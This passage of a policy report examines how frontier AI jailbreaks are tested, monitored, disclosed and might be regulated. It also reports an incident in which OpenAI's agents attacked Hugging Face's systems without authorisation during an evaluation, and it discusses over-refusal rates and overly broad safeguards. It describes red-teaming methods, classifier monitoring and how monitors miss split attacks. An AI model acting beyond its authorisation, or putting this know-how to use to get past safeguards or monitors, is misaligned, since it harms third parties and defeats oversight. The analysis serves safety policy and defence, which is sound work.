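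The agency is also reorganising. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, is replacing its directorates with five centres for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reports that the change is meant to get intelligence to battlefields faster, and that the new centres should be fully operating by January. An AI centre may make the subject more important within the agency, but the centre's first months are a poor time to take on a new testing programme.

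It is also unclear where the agency's existing AI security staff will go. The NSA (2026) now lists a Super Intelligence Security Center, apparently the renamed AI Security Center, within its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. Matishak's sources could not say what would happen to the Collaboration Center.

There are no public figures for how many people test AI models at the NSA. Paul Nakasone, who led the agency until 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's board, has described a difficult labour market for the whole national security workforce. In Otto (2026), *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*, he cited figures showing that half of that workforce is over 50, 10% is under 30 and 13.5% could retire immediately. The NSA's workforce may look different, but the agency competes with the same companies for technical staff.

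The review might not need many people. Suppose six companies each submit four models a year and the government keeps each one for 30 days. About two reviews would be under way at any time, so with ten testers on each, the programme would need about 20 people. Monitoring safeguards after release would take far more, as in the earlier example, where 30 models needed 80 testers.

The order provides no new money for either task. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources the agencies will have to build the benchmark. Congress could therefore find that the work on AI models has displaced other NSA work, or that the NSA has done little of it.

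The Congressional Research Service also says that major developers may decline to take part, that the criteria may be too narrow, or that 30 days may be too short to identify the risks. The criteria have since narrowed to exclude open-weight models. Collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would also create an attractive target for hackers. The August framework's access limits and logs reduce that danger, but they may also keep out specialists from other agencies who could help break the models' safeguards.

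### One agency as author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for review and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the agency has the job of checking for errors. Setting the threshold too high would let a dangerous model through without review, while setting it too low would waste testers' time on harmless models. The federation suggests federally funded research centres as outside assessors and wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

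The objection is slightly overstated, because other agencies help set the threshold and the director has to consult several officials before he designates a model. But they advise him and don't have to repeat his tests, so they may miss a technical mistake. An outside check would take time, though a small one could probably fit within the 30 days.

### The case for secrecy

The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do well on them, or to fail just often enough to stay below the threshold. Publishing a realistic test of hacking ability might also show foreign intelligence services which weaknesses the NSA knows about and which attacks it considers most dangerous. Companies, for their part, are unlikely to hand over unreleased models unless the government protects their trade secrets.

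These reasons apply much less to the framework. The White House has already shown it to staff from several companies, so it presumably contains no test questions. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that the public will not learn the evaluation criteria, which companies the evaluation covers or who the trusted partners are. The government could publish much of this without helping anyone cheat. Most AI developers also need some of this information, since a smaller company can hardly decide whether to join without seeing the framework.

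The most useful thing to publish about jailbreaks would be whether the reviewers test safeguards at all, and what happens when they get past them. UK AISI has published how long its experts took to break a model's safeguards, but not the method they used, and the NSA could do the same. Without at least that information, a company choosing between two covered models can't tell whether the government tested the safeguards of either.

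## Continuous testing by the developers themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI publish far more about their safeguard tests than the NSA or CAISI does. Both companies test before release, watch how people use the model afterwards, and test again when they change something. They can find jailbreaks that an agency would be unlikely to find, and start fixing them the same day. But each company decides how long to search, what counts as a serious jailbreak, and which results to publish.

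### The testing cycle

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's testers reran jailbreaks from earlier models against it, tried variations of them and searched for new methods, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Neither the old cyber jailbreaks nor the variations produced a working exploit on ExploitBench, a set of exploit-writing tasks. The search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and says it is still trying to break those protections. Four private red-teaming firms also attacked Astra, with feedback on which layer of protection had blocked each attempt, and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria.

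Anthropic tested Fable 5 with an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns per task and could go back a step whenever the safeguards blocked it. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, the attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks.

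The company also ran a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report. Participants made about 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks that worked only for particular tasks, and no universal jailbreak. The attempts averaged about 36 seconds each, so most were probably short or automated. The bounty is therefore weak evidence about attacks that take hundreds of turns.

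Once a model is in use, classifiers handle most of the immediate monitoring and blocking. On Astra, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model decides whether to block the answer. For riskier uses, further classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer partway through while another check runs. OpenAI may also apply stricter settings to an account that repeatedly triggers alerts.

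Anthropic and OpenAI also take reports from outsiders. Anthropic opened a programme for Fable 5 jailbreaks on the bug bounty platform HackerOne, and said on 30 June that it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. OpenAI's rapid-response programme also runs day and night. Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks.

There is little public information about how long repairs take. Anthropic announced its new Fable 5 classifier 18 days after the suspension. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one being used to attack power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms how severe the jailbreak is. OpenAI describes its repairs as rapid but does not say how long they take.

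### What a developer can see and change

OpenAI's testers can read Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) and the internal policies that its safeguards enforce. This helps them work out why an attack failed and what to try next. An agency gets this kind of access only if the developer offers it.

The developer also has real attacks in its traffic, including some spread across several sessions, accounts and products, while an agency can only simulate them.

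Malicious users are hard to find because they are rare. Suppose a million sessions include 100 malicious ones, and a classifier flags 99% of those and 2% of the harmless ones. It will flag 99 malicious sessions and 19,998 harmless ones, so only about one flagged session in 200 is malicious. A flag may be enough evidence to block a single answer, but not to ban the account. Before banning it, the developer has to look at what else the account has done, which requires keeping some of its conversations.

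Finally, the developer can change the system without asking anyone. At launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard that altered its behaviour on a narrow set of requests about building frontier AI, without the user being told. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an independent review on the forum LessWrong, reports that after a strong public reaction, Anthropic changed this within 48 hours so that users always see when a weaker model takes over. The original design would have made outside testing harder, because a tester could have mistaken the hidden safeguard for a lack of ability.

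### Thirty days of customer data

Anthropic keeps all prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days. The company said in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it does this to catch new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to reduce false alarms. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time a staff member looks at it.

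The rule mainly affected businesses, because Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations for a time. Some businesses had negotiated agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that the new rule overrode those agreements for Mythos-class models, with no opt-out. A company with strict confidentiality obligations therefore had to accept the storage or use an older model.

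Anthropic responded to customers' objections in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. The system lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. During the rollout, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention for their own internal applications.

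CX Today's headline *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* page still listed 30-day retention as the default, and the company can withdraw the temporary exception if customers misuse it.

The classifiers still run on traffic that Anthropic doesn't store, so these customers do not escape the safeguards altogether. But when someone reports a new jailbreak, Anthropic can't search these customers' past conversations to see whether anyone has already used it, as it can with stored conversations. It can only watch for new attempts. Even storing conversations for 30 days may not be enough if an attacker used the method six weeks before anyone reported it.

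CX Today reports that in August OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which is meant to monitor conversations without storing them. Such monitoring can be hard because some requests from software developers carry nothing that links them to a conversation. A different OpenAI monitor, which looks for unauthorised actions by Astra itself, can't piece together the full sequence of these requests or pause it automatically. A jailbreak monitor would have the same trouble with an attack split across them.

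A default of 30 days seems reasonable for models this capable. Customer-controlled storage is a fair compromise for a bank or hospital whose own staff use the model. It would be riskier with a company that resells the model to people Anthropic has never checked.

### The cost to legitimate users

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards passed a request to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes requests that Anthropic was right to block as well as false alarms. The rate also varied widely between users, because Fable 5 initially sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. A biologist would have run into the safeguards constantly, while a novelist might never have noticed them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports that examples of oversensitive filters were soon spreading online.

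The classifier added after the Amazon report made things worse for programmers by sending some of their routine work to Opus 4.8. By September Anthropic had more than reversed this. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the new model's safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

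Fable 5.1 also lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities. In June, Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get much the same help. Anthropic trained a classifier to block that bypass and, within about two months, permitted most of what people could get with it. This supports the company's claim that the researchers' finding was minor, at least apart from the exploit code. It also means that a count of jailbreaks can fall because the developer allows more.

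OpenAI's ordinary safeguards block nearly all help with writing proof-of-concept exploits, which security teams often use to confirm that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with ordinary access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. But a small charity's only security specialist may not have applied to the programme or may still be waiting to get in.

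### What company testers missed

UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, even though OpenAI had run its own huge automated search for them. UK AISI also made progress towards one for Fable 5 in what Anthropic called a "brief initial testing window" before launch. Anthropic released the model anyway. It aims to make such jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect them before attackers use them widely. OpenAI takes a similar view.

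Amazon's finding shows how a good test result can mislead. One of Anthropic's outside partners had sent Fable 5 single-message requests for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreaks. But the partner's requests were clearly harmful, while Amazon's looked like ordinary programming. Anthropic replied that Amazon's technique had reached only into its safety margin, though that doesn't explain the exploit code.

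Outside testers don't always find more jailbreaks than a developer's own staff. OpenAI's testers found new jailbreaks for Astra, while the four private firms found none that met the criteria. Both groups could see which layer had blocked them, but only OpenAI's staff could read the model's reasoning, which may have helped. The criteria may also have mattered, because OpenAI judged a jailbreak by how much forbidden help it unlocked and how much of the model's skill remained. A method that left Astra badly impaired might not have counted.

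Outside tests can also show whether a model that refuses more harmful requests also refuses more harmless ones. SecureBio found that Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. In OpenAI's own biology test, wrongful refusals rose from 1.1% to 2.2%, which OpenAI described as a slight regression. The two tests used different prompts. OpenAI also tested only the model's trained refusals, while SecureBio tested a version with safeguards, so the safeguard classifiers may account for some of the difference.

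### Whether the figures are comparable

The companies' headline figures look as if they measure the same thing, but the tests behind them were very different.

| Result | What the testers used | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4% of attacks on Fable 5 succeeded (SC Media) | An attacker that adapted over up to 400 turns, on mostly simple tasks | The model with its classifiers |
| Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks (OpenAI) | A fixed set of prompts designed to beat earlier models | The model's trained refusals alone |
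| Astra refused 82.9% of high-risk biology requests (SecureBio) | A fixed set of questions | A version with safeguards |

The 8.5% of jailbreaks that Astra failed to refuse therefore can't be compared with the 5.4% of attacks that succeeded against Fable 5.

Comparing models from the same company is also difficult. Sol refused 5.8% of OpenAI's high-risk biology jailbreaks, while Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI warns that the prompts were designed to beat older models, so low scores for those models are expected. Astra may have scored high because it had learned to recognise this style of attack. To check, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking program it had not used in training. This makes the improvement more credible, but all the prompts still came from OpenAI's own attackers.

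In June, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In September, it said that it had no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest of the five levels on Anthropic's draft scale, where ratings also depend on how much the attacker gains and how easily others could find and use the method. A universal jailbreak that was very hard to find could therefore be rated lower, so the new claim is weaker than the old one, though it may be more useful for assessing danger.

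### Testing under pressure to launch

In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic said that its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". This hurry seems to have harmed legitimate users more than it harmed safety, since a classifier that blocks most biology is easier to build than one that can tell dangerous biology from the rest. The approaching launch also led Anthropic to move staff from other teams in the month beforehand, which doubled the number of people working on the problem. It is unclear how many of them stayed on it afterwards.

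OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. It did this after OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. So a developer can hold back a valuable product, though it took a serious incident to prompt this delay.

The published figures on effort don't help much. OpenAI reported about 200,000 hours of computing for its automated search on Astra, compared with over 700,000 for the less dangerous GPT-5.6. OpenAI says that the Astra figure covers only part of the work and that its attacking programs have become more efficient. Both statements may well be true, but outsiders can't check them.

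The pace of releases after a launch also matters. Within four weeks of releasing Astra, OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a set of always-on agents called dots. The cheaper models resist jailbreaks less well. GPT-6 Luna, for example, refused 73.8% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks. OpenAI tested both models and published the results, but a rule requiring tests only of a company's most capable model would not have obliged it to.

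Neither company is known to have cut its tests short to meet a launch date. If one did, outsiders would have little chance of noticing.

### What a legal duty would have to specify

The law would have to name the events that require new tests, because a duty to test only before launch would cover neither OpenAI's August version of Sol nor the response to Amazon's report. The obvious events are a new model or version, a change to a safeguard (including loosening it), a new product that lets the model do more, and a credible report of a jailbreak, even of a rival's model if the same method is likely to work on both.

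Developers adjust classifiers often, and requiring a full expert search for jailbreaks after every adjustment would discourage repairs. A sensible rule would require developers to rerun known jailbreaks automatically after each change, and to search for new ones after major changes or every three months. In an emergency, they should be able to install the repair first and test it afterwards.

A law that sets a minimum testing effort would do better to specify what the tests must cover than to require only a total number of hours. Developers could easily meet an hours requirement with thousands of quick attempts, and the number of computing hours depends on what the company counts. The law could instead require the tests to cover every version the company offers, each field of serious misuse, long tasks with tools, and attackers who adapt and have inside information, and then set a minimum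 number of expert hours for each.

Developers should also have to try to get around their own fixes, since UK AISI expected to find jailbreaks similar to the ones OpenAI had blocked. And they should have to measure how often their models refuse legitimate requests, because a model that refuses everything would pass any jailbreak test. OpenAI acknowledges that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse such requests.

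**Records.** For each test, the developer should record the model version and settings, what access the testers had, every attempt and its result, and the dates of any repair and retest. The record should include failed attempts because without them an inspector can't tell whether the model resisted many attacks or the testers tried only a few. It should also list the safeguards in use, including any that users can't see. If the company's testers found a universal jailbreak that nobody else knew about (finding B), there would at least be a dated record of it.

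These records would contain the testers' own prompts, so the law could require companies to keep them for years with little risk to customers' privacy. Lawmakers should be more cautious with customers' conversations, perhaps requiring long storage only for those linked to a confirmed jailbreak.

The records would amount to a collection of working jailbreaks, so very few people should see them. OpenAI already writes an internal safeguards report that includes details it leaves out of the public version because they might help attackers. Its leadership relied on that report when deciding that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for launch. A public body could read such reports on the company's premises. CAISI has the skills to do this, but Congress would have to give it the right to read the reports.

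The inspectors should also be able to rerun some of the recorded attacks on the model that customers use. If a developer says it now blocks a technique 99% of the time, about three of 300 independent attempts should succeed. If 15 do, the claim is almost certainly wrong. A small team could run these checks, because the developer would already have done the slow work of finding the jailbreaks.

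## Reporting flaws: voluntary practice and proposals for a legal duty

A developer's test records help people outside the company only if someone reports what they contain. Software companies have had an accepted way of reporting flaws for decades. AI developers have adopted parts of it, but most exclude jailbreaks. Since September 2026, the European Union has required software makers to report some flaws. Lawmakers could copy that rule for AI, but without changes it would not require developers to report universal jailbreaks they find in their own tests (finding B).

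### How coordinated disclosure works in software

Under coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the software. The company gets a limited time to fix it, and then the finder publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products as well as Google's own, normally allows 90 days. The deadline gives the company a reason to act, because the details will come out even if it ignores the report.

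When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can contact them all, as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave regard it as the model for AI because no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely. Most published flaws get a number in a public catalogue, CVE, so that users can check whether they are running an affected version.

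### What carries over to jailbreaks

Private reporting and a publication deadline carry over fairly easily to jailbreaks. Posting a working jailbreak on social media gives it to criminals too, but a researcher who tells only the developer has no way to make the developer act. Keeping the jailbreak secret for a set period and then publishing it helps with both problems.

Publication is harder to carry over, because a fix may not fully stop a jailbreak. If a new classifier blocks 99% of attempts, a detailed description of the jailbreak could help attackers find the 1% that still work, or a variant that the classifier misses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that researchers should be free to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or a deadline has passed, but should keep the full prompts and the harmful answers confidential. That seems a sensible compromise,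 although it makes the claim harder for other researchers to check.

Ordinary users also gain less from publication of a flaw in a hosted model than of one in their browser, because the developer updates the model for everyone at once and users have nothing to install. Those who gain most are rival developers, businesses that have built products on the model, and officials who want to know how long the repair took.

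A jailbreak report also needs different details. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about reporting for *FLARE-AI*, point out that people can reach Claude through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, and in several versions and modes. To fix a flaw, developers need to know the model, the version, the route and the user's location, but most reporting systems collect only the model's name. A model may also refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, so a good report would include how many attempts succeeded.

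*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and many co-authors, proposed a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. The proposal grew out of a 2024 workshop whose participants, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, called for standardised flaw reports, disclosure programmes for AI, and better infrastructure for sharing reports. It covers flaws of all kinds, including conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a safety or security policy. Under that definition, a jailbreak counts as a flaw even if the code isn't faulty, so a company couldn't reject a report merely because it doesn't describe a conventional software vulnerability.

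### Where researchers can report jailbreaks now

Many companies do reject such reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting any kind of vulnerability. Of the policies that covered AI flaws, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection but only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks. Only 48 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities at all, so that 27% is at most about 13 companies. Most of the 264 don't develop frontier models, and a firm that sells an app built on another company's model may reasonably expect the model's developer to handle jailbreaks.

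The frontier developers have less excuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that SpaceXAI, Meta and Google exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google relies on the feedback buttons in its products, which let users mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the method that produced it.

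Even well-connected testers such as Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, get mixed results when they report flaws. Gleave and Barton-Cooper say that the companies listen but dispute how serious the findings are, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Both are campaigning for a better system, so they have a reason to emphasise the failures, but the Edinburgh researchers' figures are consistent with their account.

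Anthropic and OpenAI pay researchers for reporting some jailbreaks involving biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted into the programmes and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss "even resolved" jailbreaks outside the programme without its consent. It is unclear whether either company's agreement allows a researcher to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

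Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 pays nothing but has far fewer restrictions. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the pressure on Anthropic after the suspension. There may also be a good reason for more secrecy in biology, since a company can patch its software after a leak but nobody can withdraw instructions for a pathogen. That would justify keeping the model's answers secret permanently, but it would hardly justify a ban on saying that a jailbreak existed.

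### Legal protection for outside researchers

Researchers who look for jailbreaks usually break the developer's rules, because they ask for things the rules forbid. The developer can close their accounts or, at worst, sue them. Many software companies therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against researchers who follow certain conditions. If a company excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme, the promise may not cover jailbreak research either, which gives a cautious researcher a reason not to report what they find.

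Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy concerns computer security flaws, so it may not cover a researcher who gets a chatbot to give forbidden advice. It also doesn't prevent companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

A law could protect researchers who use their own accounts, harm nobody, stop once they have demonstrated the flaw and report it promptly. Criminals would claim to be researchers, but the reporting requirement would help to distinguish them, because few would have reported a jailbreak before being caught using it. Developers could still block a suspicious account while they investigated.

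Some researchers will want to stay anonymous, but Longpre and colleagues found that only three of 12 prominent reporting systems allowed it. Others may come across material that is illegal to possess for any reason, such as child sexual abuse images. Only one of the 12 systems gave guidance on this. A developer's safe harbour can't make possession legal, so the reporting form has to warn people before they attach anything.

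### Sending one report to several developers

The same jailbreak may work on a dozen companies' models. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting it to all of them could take a day or more of filling in forms. The forms range from seven fields for OpenAI's security programme to 53 for one run by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

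Their tool, FLARE-AI, replaces these with one form that has six required questions. The person reporting can choose which developers, coordinators and incident databases receive the report, or download it and send it themselves. One possible recipient is CERT/CC, whose staff review reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, as they do for ordinary software.

FLARE-AI launched as a demonstration in July 2026, when only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. Its main weakness is that no developer has to respond. CERT/CC can warn a company and publish a notice, but it can't make the company test its model or retrain a classifier.

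Developers also have their own channel for sharing flaws. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, can sign a voluntary agreement to share information on vulnerabilities and threats. The forum's *Progress Update* says this information includes risks from biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. If finding B arose at one of these companies, the agreement would let the company warn the others quickly without telling the public, but wouldn't require it to warn them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the channel, which would at least show whether they share jailbreaks regularly.

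### A common severity scale

Anthropic started work on a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after the Fable 5 suspension. In the draft that Anthropic published in July, assessors score a cyber jailbreak on four questions:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how much effort and skill it takes to turn it into an attack
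- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

They add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise the level if, for example, the developer has no quick repair, but they may not lower it. If the jailbreak adds nothing beyond existing tools, the assessment stops and the finding counts as informational.

The Frontier Model Forum has since released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which is open for comments until 21 December 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that it uses almost the same four factors as the earlier framework, each scored from zero to three. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar but found no confirmation that one was based on the other. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes the forum's version as a first attempt at a common method for cybersecurity safeguards. Neither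 scale covers biology, and the forum advises against relying on its version yet.

Both scales measure the gain against whatever tools attackers have at the time. This is sensible for deciding how urgently to repair a jailbreak, but it could cause problems in a legal reporting duty. A jailbreak that a developer has to report in January might fall below the threshold by June because somebody has released a capable open-weight model. The law would have to specify the assessment date, probably the day the developer confirmed the finding.

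The score for how easily attackers can obtain a jailbreak has a more serious problem. Anthropic's draft gives a zero on this factor to a method that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted person is keeping confidential. A universal jailbreak known only to the developer's own testers would therefore get a lower total than the same jailbreak posted online. The lower total is a fair estimate of the immediate danger, but a reporting threshold based on it would work badly because officials would hear of the method only after it had spread. A reporting duty should depend on the first two factors, which describe what the jailbreak lets an attacker do.

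*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests also considering whether the method keeps working throughout a long conversation or an agent's extended task. The industry scales may partly capture this in their measure of the attacker's gain, but it deserves a separate entry in a report because serious attacks usually take many steps.

### What the federal government has set up

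Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. Under the White House text, the clearinghouse coordinates scanning for software vulnerabilities, confirms those found, and helps to prioritise repairs and distribute patches. It can also stop companies from duplicating work when they scan the same program. The clearinghouse is mainly a response to models like Mythos, which can find flaws faster than programmers can repair them.

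The order mentions only software, although the Congressional Research Service describes the clearinghouse's subject more broadly as "AI-related vulnerabilities and threats". The order's wording would cover a flaw that someone used Fable 5 to find in a web server, but not a jailbreak of Fable 5 itself. Officials could extend the clearinghouse to jailbreaks, but the staff would need different skills, and the Treasury did not specifically request money in its 2027 budget even for the existing task.

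CNAS instead proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a standing process to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models, judge their severity and decide what to tell the public. The two agencies would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. In June, officials could have sent Amazon's report on Fable 5 to such a process, but it would still have depended on Amazon choosing to report.

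The Super Intelligence Force may recommend something firmer when it reviews how AI companies report breaches and hacks. A breach normally means somebody has got into a system without permission, so it is uncertain whether the force will consider jailbreaks. The force's work may continue past the first 120 days or move to another body, according to TechRadar.

Anthropic has asked for rules that bind its competitors too. After the suspension, it promised to share significant jailbreaks with the government, and it argued that similar arrangements should apply to every frontier developer, according to @IT's *公開3日で停止した「Claude Fable 5」が復活 AI脱獄の採点ルールも稼働* (2026). The company has a commercial interest in this, because only developers that volunteer now bear the burden.

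### The Cyber Resilience Act as a model

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for "products with digital elements", a term that covers most software and connected hardware sold in the EU. Its main requirements take effect in December 2027, but the reporting duties in Article 14 have applied since 11 September 2026.

Article 14 requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect the product's security. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Article 14 does not require a manufacturer to report a flaw it finds in its own tests if it has no evidence that anyone has exploited it.

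The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of either event, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, and one on an incident is due within a month of the fuller notification. Manufacturers send all of these through a single online platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally forwards the report to its counterparts in other affected countries, but it can delay this on security grounds. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

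The act doesn't mention jailbreaks, and it covers AI models only in certain forms. It covers a coding assistant that people install on their computers, because that is a product with digital elements. It also covers remote processing that such a product needs to work, if the manufacturer is responsible for it, so it may well cover the hosted model behind the assistant. It probably doesn't cover a chatbot that people use only through a website, but it might cover a company that distributes an open-weight model commercially.

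Even when the product is covered, a jailbreak doesn't fit the definition of an exploited vulnerability well. The definition seems meant for attackers who get into somebody else's system. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually a customer, and the victim may never have used the model. A regulator could argue that the customer exploited the developer's own system without permission. Until somebody settles the question, a developer could plausibly decide that it has nothing to report. Agent hijacking fits the definition much better because the attacker takes control of another person's session.

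### How quickly OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face attack

A reporting deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of a problem does little if the developer is slow to notice it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The agents acted without authorisation and nobody had jailbroken them, so the case is evidence only about how quickly developers notice problems.

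Under a rule like the European one, OpenAI's 24 hours would have started on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim went public, so OpenAI could have met the deadline without giving anyone an early warning. OpenAI was also running the evaluation itself and had the logs, whereas a developer might take longer to recognise one customer's jailbreak among millions of ordinary conversations.

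Although one incident can't show how fast developers usually are, this one suggests that a reporting law should require each report to give three dates: when the event happened, when the developer's systems first recorded signs of it, and when staff understood what those signs meant. A long gap between the second and third dates would show an inspector that the monitoring needs work, even if the company had met every deadline.

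### The three findings under a model duty

If Congress copied the European structure, a developer would have 24 hours to warn CAISI after getting reliable evidence that someone had used a jailbreak in a serious attack, and 72 hours to send details. Congress could also require developers to report within seven days any jailbreak that worked across a dangerous field or gave attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, whether or not anyone had used it. Other confirmed jailbreaks would go into a quarterly summary.

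When an outsider sends in a finding, the company's reporting period would start the day it arrives. Otherwise a company could delay its duty to report by leaving the email unread.

Finding A, the outsider's narrow jailbreak, would normally go into the summary. The outsider would get an acknowledgement, a decision and a date after which they could publish a general description. The developer could decline to repair the flaw because doing so would block too many legitimate requests, but it would have to say so. If the outsider and the developer disagreed about severity, CAISI could settle the dispute, ideally by trying the same task on other public models.

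The second trigger matters for Finding B, because the European rule would not require a report. The developer would tell CAISI which field the jailbreak affected, how often it worked, how long the testers took to find it, how much of the model's skill remained and when the developer expected to fix it. CAISI would then describe the type of method to other developers so that they could test their own models.

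A developer might try to avoid having to report a jailbreak by stopping its tests before they showed how broad the jailbreak was. The law could deal with that by requiring a report once the jailbreak had worked on most of the requests tried in one dangerous field.

Finding C, the real attack, would require the 24-hour warning. The developer might know only that one account had received help with an intrusion, and its first report would probably contain mistakes, so it should be able to correct the report later without a penalty. If the attacker had run an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer might learn of the attack from the news. It could then report what it knew about the weakness and warn companies that host the model, but it couldn't fix the attacker's copy.

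### Objections to a legal duty

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in a single model by combining a few simple techniques. If each combination needed its own report, CAISI would soon be overwhelmed. The duty should therefore require only one report per technique, however many variations it has.

Experience with ordinary software suggests that a duty to report only flaws known to have been exploited would produce far fewer reports than a duty to report every flaw. The CVE catalogue gained about 40,000 flaws in 2024, while CISA added fewer than 200 to its list of those known to have been exploited. CISA's list is incomplete, but the difference would still be large.

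The second trigger would add an unknown number of reports. If ten developers each filed 50 a year and CAISI spent 16 hours on each report, it would need 8,000 hours a year, or between five and six testers if each had 1,500 hours for this work, as in the earlier staffing example. That's a large commitment for a centre with tens of employees, but much less than CAISI would need to search for the same jailbreaks itself. If developers filed ten times as many reports, CAISI could check only a sample.

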